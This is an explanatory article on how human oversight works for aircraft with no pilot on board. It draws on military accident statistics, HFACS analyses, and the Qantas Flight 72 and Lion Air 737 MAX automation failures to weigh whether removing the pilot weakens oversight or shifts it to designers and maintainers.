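# Human oversight of aircraft with no pilot on board: what the accident record shows

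## What a pilot on board does for oversight, and what replaces it

An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board who can control it. Under the definition US regulators adopted, it flies "without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft" (quoted in Guzzetti and Schulze, 2008, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*). A remote pilot may fly it by radio, or it may follow a stored route by itself while somebody on the ground watches a screen. The smallest are the size of insects, and the largest include jets such as the Global Hawk, a US Air Force surveillance aircraft. Armed forces use them for surveillance and strikes, and civil operators use them to inspect pipelines, map land, watch wildfires and deliver parcels.

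Aircraft with no pilot on board have crashed far more often than crewed ones. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs's review of the human side of remote flying, gives US Army figures of 49.3 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for remotely piloted aircraft and 4.4 for crewed aircraft. The Army thinks the higher figure may be too low, because units leave many mishaps unreported. Some of the gap comes from cheaper engineering. Many uncrewed aircraft have flown with uncertified components and few backup systems, which would make them crash more often even with a pilot on board. It is harder to establish how much of the rest comes from taking the pilot off the aircraft.

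### The four steps of oversight

Overseeing an aircraft in flight means detecting that something is going wrong, diagnosing the cause, deciding what to do, and acting in time. A pilot in the cockpit helps with all four steps.

A pilot on board uses the whole body to detect hazards. *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Williams, 2008), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared the cues that reach a pilot on board with those that reach a pilot at a ground control station (the consoles, displays and radios a remote crew works from). Its results for four common hazards are below (a stall is a loss of lift, usually because the aircraft is flying too slowly).

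| Hazard | Cues in the cockpit | Cues at the ground control station |
|---|---|---|
| Engine loss | Engine noise, displays, audible warning, sideways swing of the nose (with several engines), vibration, feel of the controls | Displays, audible warning |
| Icing | Engine sound, airflow sound, displays, visible ice, vibration, feel of the controls | Displays |
| Stall | Slack controls, displays, airflow sound, vibration, audible warning, sense of motion | Displays, audible warning |
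| Turbulence | Sense of motion, displays, feel of the controls, view outside | Displays, including a turbulence warning on some systems |

Nearly all the missing cues would reach a pilot who was looking elsewhere, whereas a figure on a screen helps only a pilot who is looking at that screen. In Merlin's *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, one pilot describes the change from the cockpit: "It was like I had lost four of my five senses." When fire broke out on Swissair Flight 111 in 1998, the crew smelled smoke three minutes before they saw any. Hobbs quotes another remote pilot, who discovered a stuck throttle only after the aircraft had climbed 300 feet past the altitude where it should have levelled off.

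Williams reviewed accident reports on four US military types and judged that missing sensory information had contributed to 3.3% of all accidents for the Pioneer, and to between 16% and 19% for the Shadow, Hunter and Predator. Many of those reports had too little detail for a firm judgement. Restoring a lost sense does not always help. In a later simulator experiment, Williams gave remote pilots sound as well as pictures (*An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, 2012). They responded better to engine failures but, as the Flight Safety Foundation reported, no better to failures in heading control.

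In cloud or darkness, false sensations from the inner ear can also make a pilot on board mistake a turn for level flight. The FAA has attributed 5–10% of accidents in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) to this kind of disorientation. Nine in ten of those accidents are fatal. A pilot on the ground doesn't feel these sensations, but remote crews still lose track of where their aircraft is or which way up it is flying.

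Having several senses helps a pilot diagnose a problem because each can confirm the others. A pilot on board who feels a jolt, hears the airflow change and sees the horizon tilt has little doubt that the aircraft is in rough air. A remote pilot may see only a shaking picture, and Williams points out that a distorted signal or a loose camera would look much the same.

A pilot on board may make different decisions from a remote pilot because they could be hurt or killed in a crash. Researchers call this personal stake "shared fate". Joslin, in *Remote pilots and 'shared fates'*, argues that remote pilots have shown a detached attitude to the safety of their aircraft and have taken needless risks. The article quotes military transcripts, including "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky", but a flat tone is weak evidence about the quality of a decision. Joslin's better evidence is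 a set of studies in which remote pilots manoeuvred less aggressively once their station gave them motion cues. Motion cues make danger feel more real, but they also tell pilots what the aircraft is doing, so the studies do not show which effect caused the change. Hobbs lists the effect of shared fate on decisions as an open question.

A pilot's stake in surviving can also conflict with the safety of others. A pilot on board counts an emergency landing as a success if the occupants walk away from a wreck. With nobody aboard, the people at risk are those below and in other aircraft. A remote pilot can sacrifice the aircraft to protect them, by ditching it or by flight termination, which means deliberately ending the flight, usually by cutting power or forcing a descent. Before flying its Ikhana aircraft over wildfires in the western United States in 2007, NASA chose more than 280 places where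 it could come down if the engine failed. A pilot on board can also be the source of the danger. Joslin mentions the Germanwings suicide crash as the one case where control from the ground might have saved the passengers.

The advantage of having a pilot on board is clearest at the action step, because cables or wires connect the pilot's controls to the aircraft. A remote pilot's commands travel over the control link, a radio or satellite connection that carries commands up and data down. They arrive late or, if the link fails, not at all. A remote pilot can break the link by accident, by selecting the wrong frequency or flying the aircraft behind a hill. Hobbs observes that no pilot on board can accidentally disconnect the cockpit from the rest of the aircraft.

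### What takes the pilot's place

The pilot's work is divided between equipment and people, and much of it happens before take-off. Planners program the route and a lost-link procedure, which is the set of actions the aircraft carries out by itself if the control link fails. In flight, automation keeps the aircraft stable and on course.

The ground control station often resembles an office or an industrial control room more than a cockpit, and it may hold technicians and sensor operators as well as pilots. A crew in trouble can therefore get help from more people than would fit in a cockpit. Hobbs reports that colleagues gather around the console in an emergency, and that nobody knows how this affects the crew's teamwork. One remote pilot said it was less clear who was in command, with "multiple people who have a sense of responsibility for the aircraft".

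Crews also hand over control of large military aircraft in flight. A launch crew near the runway handles takeoff and landing, and a distant mission crew flies the rest by satellite. The settings at the two stations can differ at any handover. During one ground check, the receiving pilot's console had the parking brake off and the power at 80%, and the aircraft jumped its chocks. But an incoming crew can also catch the previous crew's mistakes. In another case, the incoming crew noticed that the previous crew had let its lost-link procedure go out of date, and that the aircraft would have flown into high ground if the link had broken.

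Maintainers have a larger role than they do with a crewed aircraft, because they can enter the ground control station, which serves as the cockpit, during the flight to reboot a frozen computer or trace a bad cable. Their errors can also go unnoticed until well into the flight. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, describes the loss of a Hunter, a US Army surveillance aircraft. A maintenance crewman switched off the autopilot during routine work and forgot to turn it back on. The first pilot flew the takeoff by eye from beside the runway, without using the autopilot, and so had no reason to notice. A second pilot then took over from inside the ground control station, where he or she could fly the aircraft only through the autopilot, and assumed that it was working. The aircraft was already descending, and the second pilot did not notice in time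 to prevent the crash.

### Three degrees of remote control

"Remote control" covers at least three different jobs.

A pilot can fly by hand over the link. The pilot of a Predator, a US surveillance and strike aircraft, can do this by moving a joystick while watching the picture from a camera in the nose. Software converts the joystick's position into an angle of bank and a rate of climb and keeps the aircraft within its limits, so the pilot does not move the control surfaces directly.

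A pilot can instead command an autopilot. The Hunter's pilot inside the ground control station turns knobs to set heading, speed and altitude, and the autopilot flies the aircraft to those settings.

A person can also supervise an aircraft that flies itself. The Global Hawk is automated from its first taxi to landing. Kurt Carraway, a former Global Hawk instructor, told a workshop that the training unit spent much more time teaching the aircraft's logic than teaching landings (National Academies, *Considerations for a Remote Pilot in Command*, 2018). A supervisor who does not know that logic cannot anticipate what the aircraft will do after a failure, and Carraway expected awareness to decline as automation increased. One person can also supervise several such aircraft, and researchers call the number a person can supervise effectively the fan-out.

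Most unmanned aircraft combine different degrees of automation. Williams (2007) surveyed 15 systems from nine manufacturers in *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*, and all of them, including the Predator, could follow programmed waypoints. Williams found that more automation made the aircraft easier to fly but left the pilot fewer options. In June 2003 the Helios, a solar-powered experimental flying wing, broke up in turbulence stronger than it could withstand. Its pilot could not steady it by hand because the designers had provided only a panel of autopilot-style inputs.

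Nearly all this automation followed rules that programmers had written and had not learned its behaviour from data. Williams concluded in 2007 that even the Global Hawk had "no autonomy", in the sense that it could not form its own flight goals and followed a route that a human had entered. The accidents Williams had collected a year earlier suggest that such systems typically fail when the software works as designed in a situation its developers did not foresee. Investigators can usually find the rule at fault, which would be much harder with a learned model.

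### How investigators record accidents

In the US armed forces, a safety investigation board looks for the causes of an accident to prevent a repeat. A Pentagon instruction, which Semper Admin Portal summarises in *DoDI 6055.07*, makes some of the information the board gathers privileged. Separate administrative investigations run alongside the board's. Outsiders who study military accidents often have to work from the less protected reports.

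The most serious category, the Class A mishap, includes any accident that kills someone, leaves someone with a permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft or does damage above a set sum. That sum rose from $500,000 to $1 million in 1989, and the Department of Defense (2009) doubled it to $2 million. Military Times' *DoD is rethinking what defines a major aviation accident* (2019) reports that the services were discussing another change, because the coatings and sensors on the F-35 fighter are so expensive that a towing accident could qualify. Counts of Class A mishaps are therefore hard to compare across decades or between aircraft of very different prices. Hobbs prefers to compare rates of destroyed aircraft, which are harder to under-report.

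The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, opened its first formal investigation of an uncrewed aircraft in April 2006, after a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The board identified the probable cause as the pilot's failure to follow a checklist while switching consoles, together with the absence of an instructor. Its 22 recommendations also covered the system's design, maintenance and regulation. AviationPros reported in *NTSB Cites Wide Range of Safety Issues in First Investigation* that the console had no equivalent of a cockpit voice recorder, so the investigators had less evidence than they would have had with an airliner.

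To sort the human causes, many analysts use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, developed it from more than 300 naval aviation accidents and from the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. HFACS has four levels:

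- unsafe acts, such as a skipped checklist item or a misjudged altitude;
- preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue or poor communication;
- unsafe supervision, such as pairing two inexperienced pilots for a night flight in bad weather;
- organisational influences, such as a budget cut that shortens training.

Shappell and Wiegmann cite estimates that human error plays some part in 70–80% of aviation accidents. They built the upper levels of their Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) so that investigators would look beyond the pilot. However, HFACS grew out of crewed flying, and Joslin notes that it does not directly account for shared fate, the fact that a pilot on board is also at risk if the aircraft crashes.

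### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that removing the pilot from the aircraft weakens oversight, because the remote crew has less information and less dependable control. Errors that a pilot on board would have caught would then go uncorrected. The rival hypothesis is that oversight shifts to designers, planners, maintenance engineers and fleet supervisors, who catch errors instead, in some cases months before the flight.

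An accident supports the weakening hypothesis if a remote crew lost a flyable aircraft because it lacked a cue or control that any cockpit provides. The support is stronger if pilots on board have recovered from a similar fault.

To support the moving hypothesis, the record must show that planners and designers detect and correct errors. A crash that began with one of their mistakes shows that the power to cause accidents has moved to them, but not that oversight has. Evidence of oversight could be a review that finds a bad route before take-off, or a software change after one crash that protects every other aircraft of the type. The incoming crew that spotted the out-of-date lost-link procedure is a small example. Errors caught in these ways are hard to count because they appear mostly in incident reports and pilots' recollections, while accident files record the errors that nobody stopped.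 This biases the accident record towards the weakening hypothesis.

A single accident can also support one hypothesis while only partly counting against the other. The Hunter crash began with a maintainer's error, which no check between the hangar and the handover found. The remote pilot then did not notice a descent that someone on board might have felt. Airliners can help to show whether someone on board would have noticed the descent and understood it in time, because their automation has also failed, with crews who had every cue, direct controls and their own lives at stake.

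## Airliners whose automation failed with pilots on board

If pilots in a cockpit also fail to catch an automation error, distance alone cannot explain why a remote crew missed a similar one. Two airliner cases allow this comparison: a Qantas Airbus in 2008 and a Lion Air Boeing in 2018. In both, conventional rule-based software pushed the nose down because it received a false angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls when that angle grows too large.

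### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. The A330 is fly-by-wire, which means the pilot moves a sidestick and computers work out how far to move the control surfaces. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report, attributes the accident to a faulty sensor unit combined with a gap in those computers' software.

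Three units supplied the angle of attack. When their readings agreed, the computers used the average of the first two. If either of those two suddenly diverged from the others, the computers held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This filter worked very well, but it could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart from one unit. Unit 1 began to produce such spikes, probably because it attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, and a false angle reached the flight controls.

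The crew had two minutes of warning that something was wrong. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain began flying by hand. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded. The speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated, so the captain flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which were steady. No message indicated a problem with the flight controls, but the captain distrusted what the systems were showing and asked the second officer to call the first officer back from a rest break.

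During that call the nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the ATSB found that the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The false command lasted less than two seconds, so the captain could recover from the dive but could not have prevented it. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

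Being on board did help the pilots interpret the dive. They described it as abrupt but smooth and purely nose-down, unlike turbulence. Williams thought a remote pilot would struggle to make this kind of distinction from a shaking picture.

The rest of the diagnosis went badly, for reasons that had little to do with the pilots being on board. Fault messages scrolled past faster than the pilots could deal with them, and they could not silence the alarms. They wrongly concluded that the flight controls had fallen back to their most basic mode. They also telephoned Qantas's maintenance centre in Sydney, where staff had access to the aircraft's fault messages in real time. The staff noticed that Unit 1 was common to the messages, but the one action they suggested, switching off a flight control computer, did not stop the warnings. During the flight, nobody in the air or on the ground worked out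 why the aircraft had dived.

The pilots made good decisions without that explanation. They chose to land at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, because they feared another dive and knew people were hurt. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, noticed that the automatic trim had stopped working, trimmed by hand, and descended in wide turns. According to AIN (2017), which retells the approach from his point of view, he worried constantly that the nose would drop again and deliberately kept the speed high. The aircraft landed 50 minutes after the first dive, and warnings were still sounding as it taxied in.

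The ATSB called the crew's response timely and appropriate. It also judged that the software flaw was very unlikely to have caused anything worse, so the safe landing does not prove that the pilots averted a crash.

Airbus made the lasting correction by giving crews a procedure for the fault and then redesigning the software, which protected every other aircraft of the type. Its earlier reviews, safety assessment and simulations had all missed the gap, and Flight 72 was the only flight the gap was known to have disturbed in more than 28 million flight hours. Designers made this correction while pilots were still on board, so it does not support the view that oversight moves to designers when the pilot is removed. Their work replaces a pilot's only if they do more of it, or do it better, once the pilot has left.

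### Two Lion Air flights with the same fault

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The evening before, other pilots had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same fault and landed safely. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives a second-by-second account of the crash.

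The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which Boeing had added to push the nose down when the angle of attack grew too high. On Flight 610 it went wrong as follows:

1. The left angle-of-attack sensor differed from the right one by about 21°.
2. MCAS relied on one sensor, so it did not detect the disagreement.
3. Once the flaps were in, with the pilots flying by hand, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down.
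4. The pilots could interrupt and reverse this movement with their electric trim switches.
5. About five seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS responded to the same false reading and pushed the nose down again.

The pilots could end the cycle by flipping two switches that cut power to the trim motor. Pilots had learned that procedure for decades, and Fortune (2018) reported that experts wondered why the crew of Flight 610 had not used it. Yet according to the Los Angeles Times (2019) summary of the final report, nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. Both accounts can be true, because the remedy was familiar but the fault was hard to recognise as a runaway trim motor. The movement stopped whenever the pilots trimmed against it, and many other warnings accompanied it.

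Boeing had counted on pilots to deal with such a failure. KNKT's contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, include incorrect assumptions during design and certification about how crews would respond. Those assumptions helped to justify relying on a single sensor, so the expectation that someone on board would catch the error made the design weaker. Manuals and training also gave no guidance on MCAS.

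Engineers had replaced the left sensor on the day of the flight from Denpasar, and the replacement was misaligned. They lacked the recommended test equipment, used an alternative method and did not record the readings. An engineer later gave investigators photographs as evidence of the work, but one photograph was taken before the part arrived and others showed a different aircraft.

The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft lifted off. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the copilot took over the flying, and the crew cut power to the trim after three automatic nose-down movements. FlightGlobal reports that they worked through checklists for unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabiliser. They also knew about the sensor repair, and KNKT thought this knowledge "may have helped".

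A third pilot was also on board. Swaragita (2019), in *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight*, reported that this pilot was qualified on the 737 MAX 8 and had been interviewed by KNKT. The headline credits the third pilot with saving the flight, but FlightGlobal's account of the final report credits the crew as a whole, so the pilot's exact contribution is less well established than the pilot's presence.

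Even with three pilots aboard, the aircraft flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker active for almost the whole flight. KNKT said in its preliminary findings that the crew should not have continued (The Jakarta Post, 2018). After landing, the crew logged disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a pressure warning light, but not the stick shaker, the nose-down trim or the switches that had solved the problem. Engineers flushed air-pressure lines, cleaned a connector, and released the aircraft for the morning flight after it passed tests.

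On Flight 610, the stick shaker activated again at take-off, now with a different captain. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds, and the captain asked for the flaps again. With the flaps further out, the automatic trimming shrank to bursts of a second or two. Extending the flaps had held MCAS off, though the crew apparently didn't realise it. About two minutes later they retracted the flaps, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and the cycle of automatic nose-down trimming began.

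Over the next five minutes MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and each time the pilots trimmed it back. The first officer handled the radio and searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist, at one point telling the captain there wasn't one. KNKT records no decision to cut power to the trim motor.

About a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to take control. KNKT's timeline does not record him explaining the trimming as he did so. The first officer trimmed nose-up in bursts of one to four seconds, too little to cancel MCAS movements that lasted up to eight seconds. Meanwhile, the captain was talking to air traffic control about altitude. When the first officer exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, the captain replied that it was OK. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than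 10,000 feet a minute.

Comparing these flights can't isolate the effect of an extra supervisor, because too much else differed. The Denpasar crew knew about the sensor repair, a different pilot was flying, and they used the runaway-stabiliser checklist. Flight 610 also very probably gained an extra person in the cockpit. About eight minutes after take-off, the captain sent for an engineer who was travelling on board, and soon after the cockpit door opened, the captain asked someone to "look what happened". About three minutes then remained before the crash, and an engineer may not have known the pilots' emergency procedures.

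The two flights show that people on board could stop the fault, but also that two qualified pilots with full physical cues and their own lives at stake could fail to. An extra supervisor may well help if they know the aircraft and have attention to spare, and they need not be in the cockpit. A colleague at a ground control station could also recommend using the cut-out switches, if the station displayed the trim movement and the remote pilot had an equivalent control.

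### How often crews deal with malfunctions

Both cases are well known because they went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how crews usually cope. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of specialists from the FAA, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and universities, is a better guide. It drew on data from trained observers who watched crews on 9,155 normal flights worldwide. Some kind of aircraft malfunction was a threat on 20% of those flights.

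The working group also reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents that involved managing an aircraft's flight path. Investigators had found that malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents and more than half of the incidents. Malfunctions were no more common in the accidents than on ordinary flights, which suggests that crews handle most of them. The comparison is rough, because the observers counted minor faults and the accident investigators looked for causes.

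Some of those successes involved faults that no checklist covered. The group's examples include a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that behaved in ways its crew did not expect near Perth in 2005, when software accepted data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. Cases like this are rarely counted as successes in the statistics. The group found very few sources of data on pilots who prevent or contain a problem. Errors caught by planners and maintainers of uncrewed aircraft are hard to count for the same reason.

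Monitoring was a weak point. In over half of the accidents the pilots were "out of the control loop", meaning peripheral to the flying and not ready to take over. In about a quarter they were overconfident in the automation. The group had selected these accidents for their connection with flight-path systems, so the figures do not describe airline accidents in general, but observers saw the same weakness on normal flights. Crews skipped cross-checks, and because the equipment was so reliable, skipping one rarely had any consequence. One airline called this a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train pilots out of it. The Qantas captain, by contrast, distrusted a display before the first dive.

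The group cites a Boeing survey in which 99% of airline pilots considered monitoring and cross-checking important, but only 47% said their recurrent training explicitly covered detecting and managing errors.

### Why taking over is the hardest part

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had explained the problem thirty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the automation and take over when it fails. Both jobs depend on abilities that the automation has stopped the operator from practising.

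Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a novice when taking over. Knowledge of how the system behaves also becomes harder to recall. Above all, the operator lacks an up-to-date mental picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled industrial plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time and probably needs more skill than usual. Constant monitoring is not a reliable safeguard, because people cannot keep their attention on an uneventful display for much more than half an hour. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

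None of this depends on where the operator sits. The first officer of Flight 610 was a few feet from the captain, but he had been reading a checklist and answering the radio while the captain learned by repetition how much trim the aircraft needed. When the first officer took over the controls, he did not have that knowledge. The argument about passive monitoring fits the captain less well, because he had been flying by hand and his difficulty was diagnosing a system that the manuals had left out.

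A remote crew that misunderstands its automation has therefore not necessarily failed because it is remote.

Bainbridge also thought the remedy should depend on how quickly the failure unfolds. Automatic shutdown suits an industrial process that is cheap and simple to stop, but not an aircraft in the air. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, while well-practised manual actions can gain time in slower ones. The Qantas dives were too quick for a pilot to prevent, and Airbus addressed them with a software change. The MCAS fault lasted for minutes, long enough for a practised response to work, as it did on the flight from Denpasar.

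Bainbridge reasoned mainly from studies of industrial operators, and in 2013 there was still little direct evidence about airline pilots. Almost every group that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in hand-flying skill, but few could document it because airlines did not usually collect the data. The working group cited a 1995 study by Veillette and colleagues, which found that pilots of more automated aircraft used the manual controls differently from pilots of less automated ones, particularly when something had gone wrong.

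## The Predator and Reaper accident record

The US Air Force acquired the Predator in 1995 and later added the Reaper, a larger aircraft that crews fly from the same type of ground control station. Both use conventional automation, which on the Reaper includes an electronic engine controller. Several teams have each sorted dozens of these aircraft's accidents by cause, enough to show whether crew errors became more common.

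### Early accident rates

Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2005) used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to review ten years of accidents with uncrewed aircraft across the US services. *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007) summarises the results. Up to the end of fiscal 2003, the Navy and Marine Corps' Pioneer had 334 mishaps per 100,000 flying hours, the Army's Hunter had 55 and the Air Force's Predator had 32. Human factors were among the causes of 68% of the mishaps.

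The Air Force's Class A rate across all its aircraft was typically in the low single digits, but the two sets of figures may not cover the same kinds of accidents. Nullmeyer and colleagues put the Predator's Class A rate for roughly the same years at 23, so the figure of 32 probably includes some less serious accidents.

One study covered all 30 Class A mishaps that Air Force Predators had through fiscal 2006. It combined safety board findings with public accident reports and a database in which Air Force analysts score each human factor from 0 (present but irrelevant) to 4 (causal). The Class A mishap rate fell from 23 per 100,000 hours in 1997–2003 to less than 11 in 2004–2006. The number of mishaps per year still rose, because annual flying time grew from under 3,000 hours to almost 60,000.

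The study also compared the Predator with the F-16, a single-engine fighter with a pilot on board. Their accident rates followed a very similar path from the first year in which each type flew more than 5,000 hours. By 2007 the F-16's rate had fallen close to the Air Force average of just under two. New aircraft evidently crash often even with a pilot on board, so the Predator's early record is weak evidence that the crew's distance from the aircraft was the problem. The comparison is imperfect because fighter pilots practise violent manoeuvres, while a Predator may circle one spot for hours. An equal accident rate could hide a real disadvantage for the remote crew.

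### From broken parts to human error

As the accident rate fell, the main cause of crashes changed. FlightGlobal reported that mechanical faults accounted for 12 of the 15 crashes in 1997–2003, and human factors for 12 of the 15 in 2004–2006.

Human-caused accidents per hour doubled, because their share of all accidents quadrupled while the total accident rate halved over the same period.

Even that doubling depends on FlightGlobal's counts, which differ from those in the published paper. Nullmeyer and colleagues attribute six of the first 15 mishaps to operators, based on the Air Force Safety Center's summaries. A chart in the same paper shows nine early operations-related mishaps. Each figure in the table is a share multiplied by the total rate, using 11 as the total rate for the later period.

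| Cause and source of the count | Mishaps in 1997–2003 (of 15) | Mishaps in 2004–2006 (of 15) | Rate per 100,000 hours, early | Rate per 100,000 hours, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 15 | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Human error, FlightGlobal | 3 | 12 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Operator error, Safety Center summaries | 6 | 12 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Operator error, chart in the paper | 9 | 12 | 13.8 | 8.8 |
| Equipment or maintenance, Safety Center summaries | 9 | 3 | 13.8 | 2.2 |

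The rate of operator-caused accidents roughly doubled, stayed flat or fell by a third, depending on how analysts classified a few early crashes. The flat estimate has the best support because it comes from the summaries used for the main comparison. If the rate did stay flat, the human share of accidents rose mainly because equipment and maintenance failures became much rarer.

The calculation assumes that each accident has one main cause and that analysts applied the same standard in both periods. It also uses flying hours to measure exposure, which suits engine failures better than bad landings, since a 20-hour flight has only one landing. All the Class A landing mishaps happened in the last three years, when the Air Force was also training many new crews. With so few accidents, a count of six could easily have been four or nine by chance.

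The split between human and mechanical causes also obscures the role of the ground control station. If an operator presses the wrong button on a confusing console, the mishap is counted as human error, although a designer could have prevented it. In four of the six early mishaps attributed to operator error, a problem with the equipment interface was also a cause. In the later period, interface problems were a cause or major factor in almost half of all mishaps.

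### What kinds of error the crews made

In the 30 Predator mishaps, analysts most often cited inadequate written procedures, fixation on one task at the expense of others, and poor system design. More than two-thirds of the accidents began en route, where the aircraft spent most of their time.

Gaps in skill, knowledge and teamwork were more prominent in the later accidents. Nullmeyer and colleagues noted that early Predator pilots had usually completed two or three tours on another aircraft, while the average newcomer at the time of writing had completed one. At least half of the new sensor operators, who work the cameras beside the pilot, came straight from basic training. Until shortly before then, the simulators had not supported training for the whole crew. Inexperience and hurried expansion could therefore explain some of the errors, even if distance from the aircraft had no effect.

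*Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) provides stronger evidence for the weakening hypothesis. It covers 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal 1997–2005. Crew members contributed to 48 of them. Tvaryanas and Thompson used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds which categories tend to occur together, to link crews' errors with weaknesses that existed before the flight, and found four recurring pathways. Two of these, covering 57% of the crew-related cases, fitted a loss of situation awareness that began with how crews perceived their surroundings.

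The errors of perception in the study are the kind one would expect from a crew that sees the world through a camera and a set of displays, but pilots on board misperceive their surroundings too, and the study had no crewed aircraft for comparison. The study also traced most of the mishaps to organisational weaknesses and to the technological environment, which includes the equipment crews use. Better displays might therefore prevent some of these errors without putting a pilot back on board.

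In *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps*, Taranto (2013) tried to separate the effect of the station from that of the aircraft by comparing the Predator and Reaper, which handle differently but use the same station. Taranto compared the HFACS categories that investigators had assigned to each aircraft's mishaps, using 88 mishaps from 2006–2011 in which human error played a part, including less serious ones. The two aircraft did not differ significantly at the four broad HFACS levels. Among 20 narrower categories, only organisational climate helped to distinguish them.

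Taranto concluded that standards for human performance should apply to the ground control station and not to the type of aircraft. Predator and Reaper crews made similar errors, which fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the study included only one type of station. The two groups also shared an employer and much of their training, either of which could produce similar errors. Every mishap in the sample involved human error, so the study cannot show whether crews of one aircraft made errors more often.

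### Why estimates of human error disagree

Published estimates of the human contribution to mishaps differ by a factor of four. Nullmeyer and colleagues collected several of them. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed 17% of uncrewed aircraft mishaps to human error. In 2005 Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable put the figure at 68%. For the Predator alone, a 2003 Pentagon reliability study gave 16%, while Williams found human factors in 67% of mishaps.

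Much of this disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. The Pentagon's figure is a share of all system failures, many of which never cause an accident. Some teams counted only Class A mishaps, while others included accidents with minor damage. Counting only accidents in which human error was the main cause also gives a lower figure than counting all those in which it contributed.

Oncu and Yildiz (2014), in *An analysis of human causal factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) accidents*, found that 65% of the 287 causal factors in 68 accidents were human. They then classified three accidents themselves, compared the results with the existing classifications, and concluded that raters can interpret the same findings differently. However, when Taranto had two specialists recode a sample of the Predator and Reaper mishaps, their agreement with the original investigators was moderate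 to good. HFACS categories are therefore usable for identifying broad patterns, but a difference of a few accidents between two periods may reflect who did the coding.

### Current rates and what distorts them

The gap in accident rates between crewed and uncrewed aircraft has narrowed considerably. The early Predator's rate was more than ten times the Air Force average, but in fiscal 2021 and 2023 the rate for the Air Force's uncrewed aircraft was between two and three times that of its crewed aircraft. In fiscal 2021, crewed aircraft had 0.94 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flying hours and uncrewed aircraft had 1.96, according to Air Force Times' *Deadly aircraft accidents declined in 2021, Air Force says* (2022). By fiscal 2023 the rates had risen to 1.18 and 2.91, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024).

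The Reaper's reported accident rate was even lower in its best years. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) gives four Class A mishaps in a record 292,000 hours in fiscal 2017, or 1.4 per 100,000 hours. The Air Force's own table now lists six for that year, which raises the rate to 2.1. Because there are so few accidents in a year, one late revision can change the rate by 50%.

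Some of the remaining gap has mechanical causes. The Predator and the Reaper each have one engine, so an engine failure usually means a forced landing, while an airliner can continue on its other engine. The Air Force also rushed many early uncrewed aircraft from development straight into operations. The Defense Science Board believed uncrewed aircraft could become as reliable as crewed ones, but only with substantial extra investment.

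The damage threshold for a Class A accident has also changed. It is now $2.5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. In the early 2000s it was $1 million, and a Predator that bounced on landing and damaged its landing gear and camera could exceed it, though the same repair bill might not count as Class A today.

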